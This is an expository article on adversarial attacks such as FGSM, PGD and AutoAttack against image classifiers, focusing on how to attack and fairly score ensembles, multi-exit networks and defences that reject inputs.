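# Attacking defences with several outputs: FGSM, PGD and fair measurement of robustness

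## What are FGSM and PGD, and what is a defence with several outputs?

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) are the two standard ways to make adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies them. A person looking at an altered picture still sees the same cat or road sign. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), reports adversarial examples against spam filters as early as 2004. It credits two research groups with showing in 2013 that an attacker can find such examples for neural networks by following gradients.

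The standard forms of FGSM and PGD attack a model that gives one answer. Some defences give several answers to the same input and then combine them or choose among them, so an attacker who targets one answer must also decide what to do about the others. The terms below come from the single-answer case and also apply to these defences.

The perturbation budget, written ε, limits how far the altered input may lie from the original. For images, this usually means that no pixel may change by more than ε. A common budget is 8/255 of the brightness range on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and 0.3 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that are almost pure black and white. Real attackers need not respect such limits, but Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) defend the convention in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* because it makes claims precise enough to refute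 and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under looser rules too.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole defence, including its weights and how it combines its outputs. Few real attackers know this much, but the assumption tests the worst case and follows an old principle of cryptography that security should not depend on hiding the design. The defence may still use fresh, secret random numbers for each query, provided the attacker knows their distribution.

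A classifier gives every class a score, $z_i(x)$, and answers with the highest. The margin is the score of the true class $y$ minus the best score among the others:

$$m(x,y) = z_y(x) - \max_{i \neq y} z_i(x)$$

A negative margin means a wrong answer. Most attacks try to increase the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the true class. Increasing the loss usually lowers the margin, but not always. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still answers correctly under attack.

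### FGSM: one step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced FGSM with a single formula:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x, y)\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one number per pixel, which measures how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. FGSM keeps only the sign of each number and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. The attack takes one backward pass through the network.

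A linear classifier for images of two pixels, each with a value between 0 and 1, gives class A the score $3x_1 - 2x_2$ and class B the score 0. The image (0.6, 0.5) belongs to class A, and the classifier labels it correctly with a margin of 1.8 − 1.0 = 0.8. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss at this point is about (−0.93, +0.62). Its signs are minus and plus, so FGSM with a budget of 0.25 darkens the first pixel to 0.35 and brightens the second to 0.75. The new margin is 1.05 − 1.50 = −0.45, and the classifier answers B. With a budget of 0.1, the margin would be 0.3 and the classifier would still answer A.

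FGSM is exact for a linear two-class model like this one. Each pixel can lower the margin by at most ε times the size of its weight, and FGSM reaches that maximum at every pixel, for a total here of 0.25 × (3 + 2) = 1.25. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that in an image with $n$ pixels whose weights have average size $w$, the total shift is $\varepsilon w n$, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness, and with ε = 0.25 on MNIST they raised one network's error rate to 89.4%.

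### PGD: many steps

A real network is only roughly linear. The gradient describes the loss close to the starting image, and by the time FGSM has travelled the full distance ε the slope may have turned. PGD takes shorter steps and measures the gradient again after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the version that most later work follows:

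$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

The projection Π brings the image back inside the budget. For a per-pixel limit, it clips any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε to the nearest edge of the permitted range. Implementations also keep each pixel within the valid brightness range.

The attacker makes four choices in PGD. The step size α has to be large enough to cross the permitted region in the available steps, but small enough not to skip over adversarial examples. The number of steps determines how long the search lasts. A random start places the first point somewhere inside the budget instead of on the original image, where the gradient may be misleading. Restarts repeat the search from new random points, and the attacker keeps whichever run succeeds. Mądry and colleagues attacked their MNIST model with steps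 of 0.01 and a budget of 0.3, so 40 steps are enough to get from the original image to the edge of the region.

The accuracy measured for an unchanged model depends on how much effort goes into the attack. That MNIST model, trained on adversarial examples, kept 95.6% accuracy under FGSM, 93.2% under PGD with 40 steps, 91.8% with 100 steps, and 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 restarts. The CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell from 56.1% under FGSM to 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps.

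The gap can be far wider for defences with several outputs. In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Philippon and Gagné (2023) trained ordinary CIFAR-10 networks and attacked them with a budget of 0.031. Under FGSM, a single network kept 20.2% accuracy and an ensemble averaging six networks kept 49.1%, which looks like a large gain. Under 200 steps of PGD, the single network kept 0.7% and the ensemble 0.5%.

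FGSM is therefore a historical attack that evaluators now keep as a sanity check. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) points out that FGSM's inventors designed it to be fast, not to find the best perturbation. Networks can also learn to resist FGSM without becoming robust. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples with a large perturbation budget, the networks overfitted to those examples and had no resistance to PGD. FGSM still provides a quick comparison, because accuracy under its single step should be higher than accuracy under PGD's many steps. If it is lower, either the PGD run or the gradients are faulty.

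### Why a measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound

A successful attack proves that the model is not robust on that input, because anyone can run the model on the altered image and confirm that it fails. A failed attack doesn't prove robustness, since a PGD run tests only a few dozen or a few hundred points in a space with thousands of dimensions and may miss an adversarial example. The true robust accuracy is the share of inputs for which no permitted perturbation makes the model fail, so it is at most the measured figure.

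Only a mathematical proof can give a lower bound on robust accuracy. Most defences have no such proof, and the networks that do were mostly designed with the proof in mind. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested an MNIST model with a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. Their attacks reduced its measured accuracy to 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy lies within a range of 0.64 percentage points.

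Mądry and colleagues offered a reason to trust PGD. They restarted it 100,000 times around individual images and found that the runs ended at many different points with very similar losses. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, though they granted that isolated points with much higher loss might exist. The conjecture has held up fairly well for networks like theirs. Croce and Hein's stronger attacks lowered the accuracy under attack of one of the group's MNIST models from a reported 89.62% to 88.50%. But the conjecture fails badly for some other networks. On a CIFAR-10 model by another group, an improved PGD left 89.48% accuracy when it used the cross-entropy loss and 0% when it used a different loss.

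One cause of such failures is rounding. If a network's scores are very large, the probability of the true class rounds to 1 and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero, so PGD has no gradient to follow. Croce and Hein showed this on another CIFAR-10 model by dividing all its scores by a constant. This doesn't change which class the model predicts for any input, but it made the attack work.

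An attacker designs an adaptive attack for the particular defence under test, choosing the loss and settings to suit how that defence works. Carlini and colleagues consider an evaluation without an adaptive attack to be of very limited use, because existing attacks have default settings that were chosen for existing defences.

Gradient masking makes a defence's gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. It leaves recognisable signs. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that seven of the nine defences they examined from a single conference relied on a form of gradient masking.

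### Auto-PGD and AutoAttack

A badly chosen step size can make a weak defence look strong, so Croce and Hein built Auto-PGD, which adjusts the step size automatically. It starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted region. At set checkpoints, the first after 22% of the steps, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving. After halving it, Auto-PGD resumes from the best point it has found. Croce and Hein abbreviate the method to APGD, but other authors use the same abbreviation for PGD on a loss averaged over a defence's random choices.

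They also proposed a new loss, the difference of logits ratio, which is the negative of the margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged, so scaling up the scores cannot shrink the gradient that the attack follows.

AutoAttack is a suite of four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss.
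- Auto-PGD on a targeted form of the ratio loss, which pushes the image towards each of nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer.
- Square Attack, a random search that reads the model's scores and uses no gradients.

The suite counts an input as lost if any of its four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 non-random models from published papers. For all but one, they got a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than ten percentage points. The choice of APGD variant still matters on recent models. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) measured the robust accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network at 70.28% with the cross-entropy version, 68.23% with the ratio loss and 67.29% with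 the targeted version, which took about seven times as long.

AutoAttack remained a popular benchmark in mid-2026, according to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026). Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) argue that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own. For example, all four attacks in AutoAttack expect one set of scores per image, so somebody has to decide how to combine a defence's several outputs before running the suite.

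### Defences with several outputs

Here, an output is any one of the predictions that a defence makes for the same input. The decision rule turns the outputs into a single answer. Five designs are common.

- An averaged ensemble adds up the class probabilities of several separate networks, its members, and answers with the class that has the largest total. Philippon and Gagné's group of six networks works this way.
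- A voting ensemble counts the members' answers. In a variant called error-correcting output codes, each member answers a different yes-or-no question about the classes, and the defence picks the class whose code lies nearest to the pattern of answers. If any two codes differ in at least eight places, the ensemble can absorb three wrong members.
- A randomised ensemble draws one member for each query and lets it answer alone. Dbouk and Shanbhag, in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, stress that the draw must not depend on the input, since otherwise an attacker could influence it.
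- A multi-exit network has classifiers attached at several depths, so that one pass yields an early prediction and later ones. Related designs split a shared trunk into several heads.
- A reconstruction defence has an autoencoder or generative model rebuild the input several times, and a classifier labels each rebuilt version. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues broke comes close to this: it runs the image through a set of random encoder-decoder models and derives a likelihood score for each class.

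All five rely on the hope that a perturbation that fools one output will not fool the others. But Goodfellow and colleagues noted early on that the same adversarial example often fools networks with different architectures or training data. Designers therefore try to make the members differ. Among the methods Dbouk and Shanbhag list, GAL trains the members so that their gradients point in different directions, and EMPIR uses coarsely rounded copies of the network.

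The two-pixel classifier can illustrate the benefit of such diversity if we add a partner that scores class A at $3x_1 + 2x_2 - 2.2$. The partner gives the image (0.6, 0.5) a margin of 0.6. The earlier FGSM image, (0.35, 0.75), fools the original classifier, but the partner still classifies it correctly with a margin of 0.35. FGSM aimed at the partner gives (0.35, 0.25), which fools the partner but not the original. So far, each attack fools only one of the two classifiers, as hoped. Whether one correct answer is enough to count the input as correctly classified depends on the scoring rule.

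But the image (0.35, 0.55) lies within the same budget of 0.25, and there both margins are −0.05. The pair is more robust than either classifier alone. A budget of 0.16 is enough to bring the original to its decision boundary, and 0.12 is enough for the partner, while fooling both at once takes about 0.23. At 0.25, though, a tester who attacked the members one at a time would wrongly report that one of them always survives.

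## How is accuracy scored when only one of two outputs is correct?

An FGSM attack on one of the two-pixel classifiers makes that classifier's output wrong but leaves the other's correct. Whether the attack succeeds depends on how the defence turns its two outputs into an answer. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the margins of the two outputs on the altered image. An output is correct when its margin is positive.

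- Any-correct scoring gives a point if at least one output is right. It fails only when the larger margin, $\max(m_1, m_2)$, is negative.
- All-correct scoring gives a point only if both outputs are right. It fails as soon as the smaller margin, $\min(m_1, m_2)$, is negative.
- Random choice gives half a point for each right output. This is the expected accuracy of a defence that tosses a fair coin for every query.
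- A selector gets the point if the output it picks is right. It has to pick without seeing the true label, for example by trusting the more confident output.
- Averaging gives a point if the true class has the highest average score.

The table applies these rules to the two-pixel image and to three altered versions of it, all within the budget of 0.25.

| Image | $m_1$ | $m_2$ | Any-correct | All-correct | Random choice | More confident output | Average |
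|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0.6, 0.5) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FGSM on the first classifier (0.35, 0.75) | −0.45 | 0.35 | 1 | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| FGSM on the partner (0.35, 0.25) | 0.55 | −0.65 | 1 | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| Aimed at both (0.35, 0.55) | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Any-correct scoring counts the pair as correct on both FGSM images, but a user of the pair might well get a wrong answer. On both images the wrong classifier is more confident, so the selector picks its output, and the average of the two outputs is also wrong.

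### How the scores relate

On any single image, the all-correct score is at most the random-choice score, which is at most the any-correct score. With two outputs and a fair coin, random choice is halfway between the other two. A selector also scores between all-correct and any-correct, because it is right when both outputs are right and wrong when both are wrong. So does a majority vote among three or more outputs. The order holds under attack even if the attacker picks a different perturbation for each score, since the perturbation that minimises one score leaves every lower-ranked score at or below that minimum.

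Averaging doesn't fit into this order. Suppose there are three classes and the true one is A. The first output gives A a probability of 0.4 and B 0.6, and the second gives A 0.4 and C 0.6. Both outputs are wrong, with margins of −0.2. Their average is 0.4 for A and 0.3 for each of the others, so the ensemble answers correctly with a margin of 0.1, although the any-correct score is zero. In general,

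$$m_{\text{avg}} \geq \frac{m_1 + m_2}{2}$$

because the strongest rival class in one output may be weak in the other. Two right outputs therefore always average to a right answer, and all-correct remains a lower limit for averaging. Any-correct is not an upper limit unless there are only two classes, where both outputs have the same rival and the two sides of the formula are equal.

When exactly one output is right, whether the averaged prediction is correct depends on how confident each output is. *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023) proves that averaging two members, or taking the larger of their scores, gives the right answer in such cases if correct predictions have a probability above a threshold of more than one half and wrong predictions fall below it. A white-box attacker can try to break that condition by making the wrong output confident, as in the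 middle rows of the table.

### One perturbation or several

A robustness claim covers every permitted perturbation δ, and with several outputs the order of the quantifiers changes its meaning. An image is robust under all-correct scoring if

$$\forall \delta\ \ \forall i:\ m_i(x+\delta) > 0$$

and under any-correct scoring if

$$\forall \delta\ \ \exists i:\ m_i(x+\delta) > 0$$

Under all-correct scoring, the attacker only has to fool one output, so we can attack each output separately and count the image as lost if either attack works. Under any-correct scoring, the same perturbation has to fool both outputs. Separate attacks can't establish this, because the perturbations they find may be incompatible. In the two-pixel example, FGSM brightens the second pixel to fool the first classifier and darkens it to fool the partner.

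The following table is invented. It sorts 100 images by what a perfect attacker could do to them within the budget.

| Group | Images | Some perturbation fools output 1 | Some perturbation fools output 2 | One perturbation fools both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | no | no | no |
| B | 15 | yes | no | no |
| C | 15 | no | yes | no |
| D | 20 | yes | yes | no |
| E | 30 | yes | yes | yes |

Each output on its own has a robust accuracy of 35%. The all-correct accuracy is 20%, because both outputs are correct only in group A. The any-correct accuracy is 70%, because only group E has no correct output. Choosing an output at random gives 45%.

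A tester who has run only separate attacks can report an any-correct figure that is too low or too high. Counting an image as lost whenever each output fell to its own attack removes groups D and E and gives 50%, which understates the defence's robustness. The tester might instead show each altered image to both outputs and count the image as lost only if both fail on it. If this happens by luck for 18 of the 30 images in group E, the tester reports 82%, which is too high because nobody searched for the perturbations that would have fooled both outputs on the other 12.

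Measurements on real networks show a gap of the second kind. *NEO-KD* (2023) presents a training method for multi-exit networks and tests it with two attacks. The "max-average" attack runs PGD on each exit separately and keeps the perturbation that causes the highest average loss over all exits. The "average" attack runs PGD directly on that average loss. For a CIFAR-10 network with three exits, mean accuracy over the exits was 48.30% under the max-average attack and 44.20% under the average attack. For a CIFAR-100 network with seven exits, the figures were 28.96% and 22.88%. These networks were trained on max-average examples, which might have prepared them for that attack, but networks trained on average-attack examples showed the same pattern on CIFAR-100, with 21.60% and 15.63%.

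The same paper measures how well attacks transfer between exits. In a CIFAR-100 network trained on adversarial examples without the new method, PGD aimed at the first exit fooled that exit on 81.55% of the images that all exits had classified correctly, and the seventh exit on 12.89%. These results don't show that the exits rarely fail together under attack, because they cover only perturbations aimed at one exit.

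In *Synergy-of-Experts*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2022) first trained an ensemble on perturbations that were each the worst case for one member. This can miss perturbations that fool every member but aren't the worst case for any of them. They therefore added a second phase, in which each PGD step attacks whichever member is currently the most confident, so the target can change from one step to the next.

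Assuming that members fail independently does not solve the problem either, because an attacker who knows the whole ensemble will look for perturbations that make members fail together. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) studies ensembles drawn from a set of models with similar accuracy and proves that, if members fail independently, the chance that a majority vote fails falls exponentially with the size of the ensemble. The intuition behind this result comes from an attack designed for a single model and not for the other members.

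### Is any-correct scoring fair?

Any-correct scoring uses the true label to decide which output counts, but a deployed defence doesn't have the true label. Ten classifiers that ignore the image, each assigned a different CIFAR-10 class that it always predicts, would have an any-correct accuracy of 100% under every possible attack. Two of them would have 20%, as would two different random guesses, while a single guess would have 10%.

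Trained networks can come close to this. In *Confident Multiple Choice Learning*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2017) trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with an earlier method that counts only the loss of the most accurate member on each image (the oracle loss). The networks became specialists. One classified 99.9% of the birds correctly and 0.0% of every other class, about what a network would achieve by answering "bird" to everything. The per-class figures, measured on unattacked images, imply an any-correct accuracy of about 97%, a random-choice accuracy of about 19% and an all-correct accuracy of zero. A single member of an ordinary ensemble reached about 84%. Averaging the specialists often gave a very high error rate, because each was confident even about classes it had not learned.

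Lee and colleagues then trained each member to spread its probability evenly over all ten classes for images outside its speciality. With five larger networks, averaging their outputs now gave 14.05% fewer errors on CIFAR-10 than an ordinary ensemble. So a high any-correct score may indicate knowledge that a better decision rule could use, but the score doesn't include that rule.

A fair comparison gives a single model two guesses as well. Top-k accuracy counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the model's k highest-scoring classes. The matching baseline for two outputs is therefore the top-2 accuracy of one model, under an attack that tries to push the true class out of the top two. In terms of margins, the attacker has to make

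$$m^{(2)}(x,y) = z_y(x) - \left(\text{second-highest score among the other classes}\right)$$

negative, which means that two wrong classes must both overtake the true one.

An ordinary attack doesn't test whether the true class stays among the k highest-scoring classes. Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020), in *Geometry-Inspired Top-k Adversarial Perturbations*, point out that such attacks often just swap the top two classes, leaving the true class second. Their attack, kFool, treats the boundaries between the true class and its nearest rivals as flat. A step towards one boundary may lead away from another, so kFool scales the directions to all k boundaries to the same length, adds them up and moves along the sum, repeating until the true class leaves the top k. The researchers also built a single perturbation, changing no pixel by more than 10/255, that pushed the true class out of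 the top three for most images from ImageNet, a photo collection with 1,000 classes.

*GSBA$^K$* (2025) uses the same criterion for attackers who can see only a model's scores, counting an untargeted attack as successful once the true label is outside the top K. *T$_k$ML-AP* (2021) notes that an attack which succeeds against the top k also succeeds against any smaller number of guesses, but not necessarily against a larger one. The baseline and the defence therefore each need an attack whose loss matches how they are scored. Measuring top-2 accuracy under ordinary PGD tends to overstate the baseline's accuracy and make the two-output defence look worse than it is.

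Allowing extra guesses can raise accuracy far more than chance alone would. *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2019) studies a classifier that labels many noisy copies of an image and ranks the classes by how often they come up. This makes it possible to prove, with a small chance of error, that the true class stays in the top k when the image is perturbed. On ImageNet, with perturbations limited to a Euclidean size of 0.5, the proven accuracy was 46.6% for one guess, 57.8% for three and 62.8% for five. Going from one guess to three added 11.2 percentage points, whereas two extra random guesses among 1,000 classes would add only 0.2. The gain is larger because the true class often ranks just behind a wrong first guess.

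Accuracy under attack shows the same effect. With the average attack on ImageNet, the exits in *NEO-KD* had a mean top-1 accuracy of 29.98% and a mean top-5 accuracy of 56.70%. The top-5 figure is probably too high, because the attack raised the ordinary cross-entropy loss and did not aim to push the true class out of the top five.

The top-2 baseline slightly favours the single model, which always gets two different guesses, while a defence's two outputs often agree and so amount to one guess. A defence that beats the baseline has therefore gained more than the benefit of a second guess. If it falls short, it helps to know how often its outputs disagreed.

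### When two answers are legitimate

Any-correct scoring is appropriate when a person or a separate program actually chooses between the answers. Lee and colleagues describe systems that produce a set of plausible answers and then pick one, such as pose estimators that use neighbouring video frames to choose among several guesses. A human operator can also make the choice. In image search and photo tagging, users see several labels and can ignore the wrong ones. But if a program makes the choice, it is part of the defence and a white-box attacker may attack it too, so the correct score is the accuracy of the whole system.

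Leino and Fredrikson (2021) point out in *Relaxing Local Robustness* that an image with two subjects can have more than one right label, so choosing one is arbitrary. They also consider some mistakes, such as confusing a leopard with a jaguar, more understandable than others. Their relaxed standard counts an image as robust if, for some k up to a limit K, no permitted perturbation changes the set of the k highest-scoring classes, though their order may change. A stricter version accepts only sets of classes that the designer has declared interchangeable, such as highways and pastures in satellite images.

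This standard needs no true label. Leino and Fredrikson contrast it with the guarantee by Jia and colleagues, which concerns one particular class, usually the true one, and is therefore hard to apply to unlabelled images in deployment. Any-correct scoring also needs the true label, so it works as a measurement on a labelled test set but not as a decision rule in a running system.

A score should penalise wrong answers even when several answers can be correct. *MultiGuard* (Jia, Qu and Gong, 2022) does this for images that contain several objects by reporting both precision, the share of predicted labels that are right, and recall, the share of true labels that the system found. On a standard set of photographs, with three predicted labels per image, the method had a guaranteed recall of 66.4% but a guaranteed precision of 31.3%. Predicting more labels can raise recall, but each wrong label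 lowers precision. Any-correct scoring is similar to reporting recall alone, because wrong outputs do not lower the score.

If a system has to act on a single answer, a correct second answer helps only if the decision rule selects it. All-correct scoring is better when an attacker can influence which output the system uses, or when each output triggers its own action.

*Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (Stimberg, Chakrabarti et al., 2023) applies the same reasoning to several versions of an input. Someone who wants to get a forbidden image past a content filter can try one obfuscation after another, so the benchmark counts an image as correct only if the classifier recognises it under all three obfuscations that the designers kept out of training.

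### Two published scoring choices

*NEO-KD* reports the accuracy of each exit and the mean over the exits. In one of its settings, the available time determines which exit's prediction is used, so the relevant figure is the accuracy of that exit, ideally under an attack aimed at it. The mean is the random-choice score, which is the expected accuracy of a network that picks each exit with equal probability.

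For some of its attacks, however, the paper counts an altered image as adversarial only if it fools every exit. Any-correct scoring uses the same criterion, but the results table still gives the accuracy of each exit. On CIFAR-100, the network had a mean accuracy of 22.82% under 100 steps of PGD and 39.35% under a version of AutoAttack adapted to several exits. AutoAttack is normally the stronger test, but the paper says it was weaker here because it was designed for networks with a single exit.

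The success criterion probably contributes to this. An image that fools six of the seven exits counts as a failed attack. If the attack falls back on the original image, all seven exits may classify it correctly, including the six that the attack had fooled. The results for AutoAttack and for an adapted Carlini–Wagner attack, which works on the margins, are also identical to two decimal places at all seven exits, so one row may be a copying error. These figures are therefore not evidence that the network withstands AutoAttack better than PGD.

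*Synergy-of-Experts* scores the answer that its defence actually gives. Cui and colleagues wanted to avoid voting because it fails whenever the right answer is in the minority. They argue that always using the best member would be at least as accurate as a vote. Their best member is the one with the lowest loss on the true label, so finding it requires the label. Even then, the argument does not hold exactly for cross-entropy. A wrong member that gives the true class 0.45 and a rival 0.55 has a lower loss than a right member that gives the true class 0.40 and two rivals 0.30 each. If two such right members outvote the wrong one, the vote is correct even though the member with the lowest loss is wrong. Choosing the member with the largest margin for the true class would fix this.

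The true label is not available when the defence is deployed, so each member has a second head that estimates the probability that member gave to the true class. The defence returns the answer of the member with the highest estimate, which makes it a selector in the strict sense. An attacker can target the estimates as well as the predictions, and Cui and colleagues tried two such attacks. One lowers the chosen member's estimate, and the other tries to make members give high estimates when their answers are wrong.

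On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.03, the selector's accuracy was 47.8% under ordinary PGD and 45.6% under the adaptive attack. The best of the four competing ensembles had 41.1%. At 0.06, however, the adaptive attack reduced the selector's accuracy to 22.1%, below the 23.4% of an ensemble called ADP, although ADP was about ten points less accurate on clean images. All these figures come from 1,000 test images, so small differences mean little.

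### Scoring a defence that can refuse to answer

A defence with two outputs can also refuse to answer when they disagree. It then answers correctly when both outputs are right and wrongly when both make the same mistake. The share of correct answers equals the all-correct score. The share of images without a wrong answer is at least the any-correct score, and higher if the outputs sometimes make different mistakes. The same defence can therefore score very low or very high, depending on whether the tester counts refusals as failures or successes.

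*Defending from adversarial examples with a two-stream architecture* (Ge, Tu and colleagues, 2019) describes a looser version of this design. One network takes the image at 299 by 299 pixels and the other at 32 by 32. The defence compares the first network's top five classes with the second's top two. It accepts a shared class if the first network gives it at least 10% and the second at least 20%, and otherwise rejects the image as adversarial. When a multi-step version of FGSM targeted the high-resolution network on a selection of ImageNet pictures, the defence rejected 98.5% of the images, misclassified 1.5% and classified none correctly. Its robust accuracy is therefore 0% if a rejection counts as an error and 98.5% if it counts as a success.

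The higher figure also depends on a weak attack. Every attack in the experiment targeted one of the two networks and barely affected the other. Ge and colleagues concluded that the networks' mistakes are unrelated. They acknowledged that an attack effective against both would be a disaster for their defence, but they did not try one. To beat the defence, a single perturbation would have to make both networks accept the same wrong class, which is harder than fooling both. How much harder remains unknown, and attacking the networks separately cannot show it.

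*GAT* (2019) points out that error and accuracy no longer add up to 100% when a model has a reject option. It counts any rejected adversarial image as handled correctly and only accepted mistakes as errors. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) notes that this kind of scoring does not penalise a defence for rejecting images with even infinitesimal perturbations. It proposes a curve of results that runs between strict and lenient counting.

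Rejection can also discard correct answers. According to *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021), CIFAR-10 networks trained on adversarial examples still classify more than half of the attacked images correctly. The paper therefore recommends rejecting the images that the network would get wrong, whether or not someone has altered them.

The tester must report how many clean images the defence rejects, because a defence that rejects everything never gives a wrong answer. *ATRO* (2020) shows this by assigning a penalty of c to each rejection and 1 to each wrong answer. If c is zero, rejecting every image is optimal. With two classes and c at one half or more, there is no reason to reject, because guessing at random has an expected penalty of one half. *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) instead includes false alarms in the score by counting each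 rejected clean image as an error, with no penalty for rejecting perturbed images.

Ge and colleagues report that their defence wrongly rejected 11.0% of clean car pictures, 6.4% of clean aircraft pictures and 13.3% of clean pictures in the ImageNet selection. If one picture in 1,000 were adversarial, the ImageNet rate would mean about 133 clean pictures rejected for each adversarial picture submitted. They suggest using the rejections to find malicious senders, whom a server would block only after several suspicious images. In 50 simulated runs with 9,000 honest senders each, the server blocked 17 honest senders in total. These rates of wrongly rejected pictures may be tolerable for such a server, but they would be a serious problem for a system that needs an answer to every picture.

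The number of false alarms also depends on the rejection threshold, which the designer can change. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting how much clean accuracy the defence loses at each threshold. They add that some applications may reject noisy pictures along with adversarial ones, while others must still classify pictures with ordinary noise correctly. For the latter, the tester should also measure false alarms on noisy pictures.

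## How can one perturbation fool several outputs at once?

PGD takes the same kind of steps against several outputs as against one, but it lowers a different quantity. A defence with k outputs has k margins, $m_1$ to $m_k$. Each step needs a single direction, so the attacker has to combine the margins into one number, the attack loss. The best way to combine them depends on which score the tester wants to measure.

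### Attack losses and the scores they test

The procedure below looks for an image on which every output is wrong, which is what any-correct scoring requires of an attack.

```
x' = random point within the budget around x
repeat T times:
    m_1, ..., m_k = margins of all outputs on x'
    J  = attack loss computed from m_1, ..., m_k
    x' = x' - α · sign(gradient of J with respect to x')
    x' = x' clipped to the budget and to valid brightness
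    if every output is wrong on x': return x'
return "no adversarial example found"
```

Only the line that computes J differs between the following attacks.

- An attack on one output uses $J = m_j$ and ignores the other outputs.
- The summed-loss attack uses $J = m_1 + \ldots + m_k$. Published versions more often raise the sum or average of the cross-entropy losses.
- The hardest-output attack uses $J = \max_i m_i$, the margin of the output that is currently hardest to fool.

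The maximum takes its gradient from one output at a time, and which output that is can change at every step. A smooth maximum avoids the sudden switches:

$$J_\tau = \tau \log \sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{m_i/\tau}$$

The gradient of $J_\tau$ is a weighted average of the outputs' gradients, with weights proportional to $e^{m_i/\tau}$, so the output with the largest margin gets the most weight. When the temperature $\tau$ is small, the attack is close to the hardest-output attack. When $\tau$ is very large, the weights are nearly equal and the attack follows nearly the same direction as the summed loss. $J_\tau$ exceeds the largest margin by at most $\tau \ln k$.

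The stopping test has to fit the score as well as the loss does.

| Score | Loss to lower | When the image counts as lost |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of output j | $m_j$ | Output j is wrong |
| All-correct | $m_j$, in a separate run for each output | Any run makes its output wrong |
| Any-correct | $\max_i m_i$ or $J_\tau$ | Every output is wrong on the same image |
| Average | Margin of the averaged scores | The averaged answer is wrong |
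| Random choice | $\sum_i \max(m_i, 0)$ | In part: each wrong output costs 1/k |

The clipped sum in the last row stops counting an output once it is wrong, so making that output more wrong does not help the attack.

The summed loss is exact for a defence that averages the scores of two-class outputs, because the margin of the average is the average of the margins. In other cases it is only a proxy. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that targeted attacks, which push an image towards a chosen class, worked better with summed losses than with the loss of the averaged probabilities. The loss of the averaged probabilities is hard to optimise because it takes the logarithm of an average. The average of the separate losses is an upper bound on that loss, so an attacker who lowers the bound for the chosen class also pushes the ensemble towards that class.

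For an untargeted attack, which raises the loss on the true class, the bound gives no guarantee, because the members' average loss can be high while the ensemble is still right. Suppose an ensemble has three members and two classes, and on one altered image the members give the true class probabilities of 0.0001, 0.9 and 0.9. Their average loss is 3.14, but the ensemble is right because the average probability is 0.6. On another altered image, all three give the true class 0.4, so every member is wrong, but the average loss is only 0.92. An attack that maximises summed cross-entropy selects the first image, although only the second fools the ensemble.

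The loss used for each output also affects the attack's strength. In *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos switched between losses such as cross-entropy and the margin within a single PGD run. This attack was stronger than PGD with any one loss on all 25 robust models they tried. Those models had one output each, but a tester can easily repeat a multi-output attack with a different loss.

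### An example with two margins

Suppose an attacker can make two changes to an input, a and b, each between −1 and 1. The defence has two outputs, each choosing between two classes, with margins

$$m_1 = 1 - 3a, \qquad m_2 = 0.5 + a - b$$

Both outputs are correct on the original input, where a and b are zero. Raising a lowers output 1's margin but raises output 2's, while raising b lowers only output 2's margin.

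The sum of the margins is $1.5 - 2a - b$, so the summed-loss attack increases both $a$ and $b$ as far as it can. It ends at (1, 1), where the margins are −2 and 0.5. Output 2 is still correct, and its margin is the same as at the start. FGSM on the sum reaches this point in one step, and PGD on the summed cross-entropy ends there too.

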